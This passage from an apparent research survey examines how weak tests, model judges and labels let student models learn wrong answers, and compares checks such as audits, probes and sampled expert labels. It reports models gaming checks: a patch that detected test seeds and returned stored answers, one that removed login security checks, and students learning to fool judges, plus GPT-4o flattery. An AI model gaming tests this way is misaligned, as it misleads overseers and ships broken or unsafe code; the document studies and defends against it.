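| It also behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| It differs on an input that the task describes | 8.2% | 21.8% |

The conclusion in the last row is the most tentative, because a patch can differ from the reference in ways the task doesn't specify. The rate more than doubled with a better attacker, so a test suite that seems adequate for one student may be inadequate for its successor.

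These figures measure what a model could do without being caught when it tries. To see what tests had rewarded in practice, Rajan examined patches from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The developers had kept only patches that passed the tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on an input that the task described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. One wrong patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers. Another removed security checks from a login service.

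On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with carefully written tests, the estimates vary even more. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from each reference fix, and on 36 of 106 tasks (34%) at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks. Rajan's attacker beat the tests on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) with a single round of attempts. A model reviewer judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard (0.9%) to be wrong. For a student trained on existing answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong matters most. In reinforcement learning, the student can learn to exploit the weaknesses that an attacker finds.

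Loose tests can also make training look more successful than it is. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 training tasks whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix, which is the usual check. On 5,351 (30%), a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. When the researchers strengthened the tests, the student seemed to master fewer training tasks but did better on held-out ones, so a developer who went by the training reward would have kept the weaker tests.

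### Errors in the audits

Audits can also be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed, which cut the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that on 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests required details specific to the reference patch. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation.

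Other audits had trouble confirming the errors they found:

- In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of suspected accepted errors that the audit confirmed as wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the researchers corrected its rules. Some of the rest were correct programs that the extra tests had wrongly rejected.
- *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had two people check 15 patches that its model-based audit had labelled as accepted errors. One person judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12.
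- Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to close loopholes also failed on the correct fix.

The original tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags tests in SWE-bench Verified that require behaviour the task doesn't specify. It flagged such tests in 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, and in 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. A student trained on such tasks may have to guess the reference author's choices to earn the reward.

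A language model used as a grader may give different verdicts on the same answer. *Veritas* tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for models that use tools, by having it grade identical answers twice at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, the judge failed answers that were off by 4%, although its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%.

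None of these audits covers human ratings like those that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Auditors cannot check a thumbs-up against a reference program, and when two raters disagree about which answer is better, that alone does not show that either is wrong.

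## Cost and reliability of each check in a training pipeline

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it had to weigh test results against the doubts of a few testers. A developer who suspects a student model of copying its supervisor's mistakes has more checks available, but rarely has the resources to run them all. In the table, "shared errors" are mistakes that every available reference makes, including the experts.

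| Check | Needs | Main cost | Random errors | Systematic errors | Shared errors | A measured failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the supervisor | Answers of known quality | Preparing the answers | Yes | If the audit includes them | No | Predicted a loss of 0.31 where the real loss was 0.08 |
| Trusted test set | Gold labels | Expert time | Yes | Yes, unless rare | No | Models improved on easy chess puzzles but not on hard ones |
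| Several judges | Other judges | Judge calls | Usually | Where the judges differ | No | Nine models agreed on 319 answers, and 29 were wrong |
| Loss on each example | Training record | Little, unless it takes extra runs | Mostly | Sometimes | No | No better than guessing on a class with mostly wrong labels |
| Linear probe | Model weights, gold labels | Gold labels | Usually | If the model represents the right answer | A hint at most | Perfect on held-out data, reversed where the true and rewarded answers differed |
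| Anomaly detector | Model weights, trusted examples | Following up flags | Rarely | If the student switches methods | A hint at most | AUROC of 1.00 on addition, 0.57 on a language task |
| Gradient fingerprints | Model weights, 32 inspected answers | A backward pass per answer | Rarely | Some shortcuts | A hint at most | F1 of 16% once over 90% of answers were hacks |
| Altered tasks | A change with a known effect | Writing the changes | No | The kind they target | The kind they target | Researchers had to discard 54 of 348 altered tasks |

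The last column gives measured results, each from a single experiment. The three columns before it are judgements, because no experiment seems to have run all these checks on the same student.

### What each check costs

Expert time is usually the largest expense, and its price varies widely. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians averaged 17.7 minutes to write a marking rubric for one case, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A language model wrote one for $0.02. Physicians who prepared test cases for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) received about 11,000 yen per case for a planned hour of writing and review. Those who compared pairs of responses for *ProMedical* (2026) received $4 for about half an hour's work. Five hundred labels would cost $14,750 at $29.50 each and $2,000 at $4. Marking an answer right or wrong may take less time than any of these tasks.

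A single judge call takes little compute, but a large job can need many of them. The automated grader in *JHealthBench-L* made about 7,300 judgements an hour on one GPU. At that speed, grading 100,000 outputs would take about 14 hours with one judgement each, or about ten days with the roughly 18 judgements per response that the benchmark used.

A judge also needs human labels to correct its mistakes, and these can cancel the saving. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models mark each other's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. It compared using human labels to mark a model's answers directly with using them to measure a judge's error rates and correct its verdicts. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5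 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as using no judge, because it was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

At October 2026 prices, each of the six useful pairings saved money if a human label cost more than that pairing's break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. All six would save money at $29.50 a label, and four would at $4. These results apply to a correction that relies fully on the judge. Power tuning can give a poor judge almost no weight, so with enough labels it should do no worse than direct marking.

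A probe costs little to run if the model has already produced the activations, as with the small classifier in *Trust Functions*. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), capturing one layer of a 7B model added no measurable delay for single inputs and 0.067% for batches of eight, not counting the probe itself. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives formulas for the extra computation:

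probe on the last token ≈ 2H operations

language model that reads the text ≈ 2PL operations

Here H is the number of activations per token, P is the number of parameters in the second model, and L is the length of the text in tokens. With 4,096 activations per token, a second model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens, the probe takes about 8,000 operations and the second model takes 16 trillion. The probe loses most of this advantage if the developer has to run the text through another model to get activations, as with answers from a commercial model or a person.

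Google DeepMind has used probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a different task from finding copied errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, existing probe designs trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

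Gradient checks take more compute, because the developer has to run each response through the model again and compute a backward pass. Wang and colleagues made their gradient fingerprints 3.6 times faster to compute by using five layers instead of all the parameters. The slowest detector described earlier takes 12 seconds per example, so checking 100,000 outputs would take about two weeks.

To score training examples with models that never saw them, a developer can split the data into five parts and train five models, each on 80% of the data. This takes about four times as much computation as one ordinary run. Yet one method that Pickler and colleagues tested on a credit-fraud dataset missed more of the wrong labels with separate models (25%) than with a single model (11%).

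Developers can also improve rewards during training, though the extra checks take time. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, a small model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. This added 6% to the time per training step and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another combination of rules and a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to training time. Rechecking only rejected answers cannot catch wrong answers that the rules accepted, and the model can mistakenly accept more.

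### Dividing 500 labels among 100,000 outputs

Suppose a student has answered 100,000 yes/no questions and the developer can afford 500 expert labels. Like student B, this student is right on 88% of the questions and disagrees with its supervisor on 16%. An anomaly detector flags 4,000 of the answers on which the student and supervisor agree. The developer puts each answer into exactly one group and samples at random within each group. The table shows what the experts would find on average.

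| Group | Outputs | Labels | Chance of selection | Student errors found | Weight per error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and supervisor disagree | 16,000 | 120 | 0.75% | 30 | 133.3 | 4,000 |
| They agree, flagged | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 32 | 50 | 1,600 |
| They agree, not flagged | 80,000 | 300 | 0.375% | 24 | 266.7 | 6,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | | 86 | | 12,000 |

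The labels on disagreements show whether the student has improved on its supervisor. The student is right on 90 of the 120 disagreements and the supervisor on the other 30, so the student's accuracy is 8 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

The labels on flagged outputs show whether the detector is worth using. Here 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 8% of the unflagged ones. The developer can search the 32 errors for a common cause.

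The 300 labels from the remaining 80,000 outputs find the fewest errors per label, but only they measure the mistakes that every other signal missed. Those mistakes make up more than half of the student's errors.

The experts marked 86 of 500 answers wrong, or 17.2%. This overstates the student's error rate because the developer sampled more heavily where errors were likely. To correct for this, the developer counts each error as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A wrong answer with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 when it is selected and 0 when it is not, so on average it counts as 0.02 × 50 = 1. Every other wrong answer also averages 1, so the total is correct on average even if the detector is useless. Here the total is 12,000 errors, or 12%.

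The weighting works only if every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the developer had labelled only disagreements and flags, the 6,400 errors in the largest group would have had no chance of selection, and no weighting could have accounted for them. Picking the most suspicious flags by hand would also make the calculation invalid.

The developer can estimate the error imitation rate from the same labels. The student repeated an estimated 8,000 of its supervisor's mistakes (6,400 + 1,600) and corrected an estimated 12,000 (90 × 133.3), so the rate is 8,000/20,000 = 40%. The margin of error is about 8 points, compared with almost 10 for 500 labels chosen at random from all the outputs. The estimate of the student's overall error rate has a margin of about 2.8 points under either plan. The developer still needs a gold-trained baseline to tell how many of the repeated mistakes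 the student copied.

Weighting removes bias but not noise, and dividing the labels poorly among the groups can add a lot of noise. Splitting the 500 labels equally would raise the margin on the overall error rate from 2.8 to 3.5 points. Choi and colleagues measured the same effect when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 4.6 points when each group got the same number and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. Labelling 200 answers at random would have given a typical error of about 2.8 points.

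A developer may want to label a few outputs first and use the results to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. Pooling the two rounds can introduce bias, because the first results influenced the size of the second sample. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the first-round results as they are and using only the second round to estimate results for the remaining outputs.

If a judge has scored all 100,000 outputs, the developer can combine its scores with the expert labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a formula that extends prediction-powered inference to unequal chances of selection:

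estimate = (1/N) × [sum of predictions over all N outputs + sum of (gold − prediction)/(chance of selection) over the labelled outputs]

A bad prediction makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. The reduction in expert labels depends on R², the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If R² is 0.7, 65 expert labels and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 expert labels alone. Even with unlimited judge ratings, matching that precision would take at least 60 expert labels. A judge that matches human preferences 68% of the time, as GPT-5.2 did in an earlier example, has an R² of about 0.13 on evenly balanced choices, which raises the minimum to about 174 expert labels. Kim also found that collecting more expert labels where the judge is less reliable reduced the number needed by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the judge's reliability varied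 moderately.

### Which check to run when

The supervisor should be audited first, because correcting a faulty label or test before training costs less than retraining the student. Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error on only 60 cases without training a model, but they needed a short pilot run to find out how often the verifier gave every answer the same score. In work that Gupta and Joshi survey, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the problem. Another team repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

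An audit measures the supervisor's performance only on the answers it covers, and the student may later write different ones. One verifier that worked without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the student's outputs at the start and end of training.

During training, the developer should plot accuracy on a trusted test set next to the reward. If the questions have fixed answers, the same gold labels can score every checkpoint at almost no extra cost. Essays and other open-ended answers need new labels each time, so labeling 200 answers at each of ten checkpoints would take 2,000 labels. A developer who cannot afford that could have experts label answers at a few checkpoints and use a calibrated judge at the rest.

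Labels used to improve training should come from a different sample than labels used to measure the remaining mistakes, because targeted labels correct more mistakes but random ones give a better measurement. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Gold labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, auditing a larger share of the initial accepted errors left fewer errors at the end of training.

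Probes, anomaly detectors and changes in word frequency can help the developer decide where to look next, but their thresholds need testing on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used 100 negative examples to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms at or below 10%, but the rate on one test was 18.7%. With 23 examples, the method could not set a threshold. Experts should therefore check a random sample of the flags before anyone discards data or changes the reward. If the errors seem to have a common cause, a matched run without the suspected reward is the strongest way to confirm it, but also one of the most expensive.

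Before release, the developer needs fresh labels for a random sample of the final student's outputs, from experts who have not seen the supervisor's answers. It also helps to decide, before seeing the labels, what result would block the release. If the 500 labels in the example must cover the whole project, the developer could keep 200 for this final test and divide the other 300 in the same proportions, into 180, 72 and 48. The margin on the error rate would be about 3.6 points during development and 4.5 points in the final test. How many labels to reserve is a judgement that depends on how much harm releasing a bad model would do.

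### Why a check loses value with reuse

When a developer uses a test set to choose a checkpoint, the winner's score on that set tends to be too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 88% accurate and the developer scores them on 250 questions. If their scores varied independently, the best would appear about 92% accurate. Checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. If the scores had a correlation of 0.8, the winner would look about 1.7 points better than it is. Scoring the winner on unused questions removes this bias.

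A check can catch a smaller share of errors after developers fix the ones it finds, because more of the remaining errors are of kinds it tends to miss. Suppose a student makes 1,000 errors of a kind that a detector catches 80% of the time and 1,000 of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. The detector catches 45% of the errors. After the developer removes those, 200 of the first kind and 900 of the second remain. If the next version of the student makes errors in the same proportions, the same detector will catch only 23% of them.

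A check can lose more reliability when it becomes part of the reward, because the student then learns to satisfy it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted certain meaningless tokens as correct answers. Retraining the judge on those tokens cut the average number of errors it accepted during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42. But a new search found other tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

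A student can still learn to fool a judge that is kept out of the reward. In another study in the survey, students trained against judges that reason before answering learned to write responses that also fooled a separate "gold" judge. These responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The final check should therefore use a different source of judgement as well as new questions. If the developer uses the results of a failed check to improve the student, the next version needs another set of unused labels.

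### Which checks work well together

A second check is useful if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Labelling the disagreements between student and supervisor, along with a random sample of their agreements, works well because the two groups cannot overlap and the agreements can reveal mistakes that the student shares with its supervisor. Running the student's code and renaming the objects in a problem also catch mistakes that a judge or an ordinary verifier can miss.

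Adding another similar judge often helps much less. The nine models, for example, were worth about two independent votes. No number of judges can reveal a mistake that they all make. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that, for numerical labels, adding the same error to every supervisor's labels leaves their disagreements unchanged but can change which combination of supervisors is best for the student. Held-out labels from the same supervisor also can't reveal mistakes they share with the training labels, and neither can a probe trained on that supervisor's labels. Two anomaly detectors that read the same activations often struggle on the same tasks.

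A developer can also combine a cheap check with an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide, and in one comparison it cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. Cases in which the probe was confident but wrong were never sent to the language model, so a developer who uses this method should also send it a small random sample of the cases the probe classifies confidently.

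The 500 labels can be used to test whether a new check adds anything. Neither the disagreements nor the anomaly detector picked up the 24 errors among unflagged agreements. If a new detector flags 12 of them and only 5% of the correct answers in the same sample, it adds a good deal. If it flags only one, it probably misses the same kinds of errors as the existing checks. With only 24 errors, a measured catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so this test can distinguish a very useful check from a nearly useless one but cannot rank two that are close.
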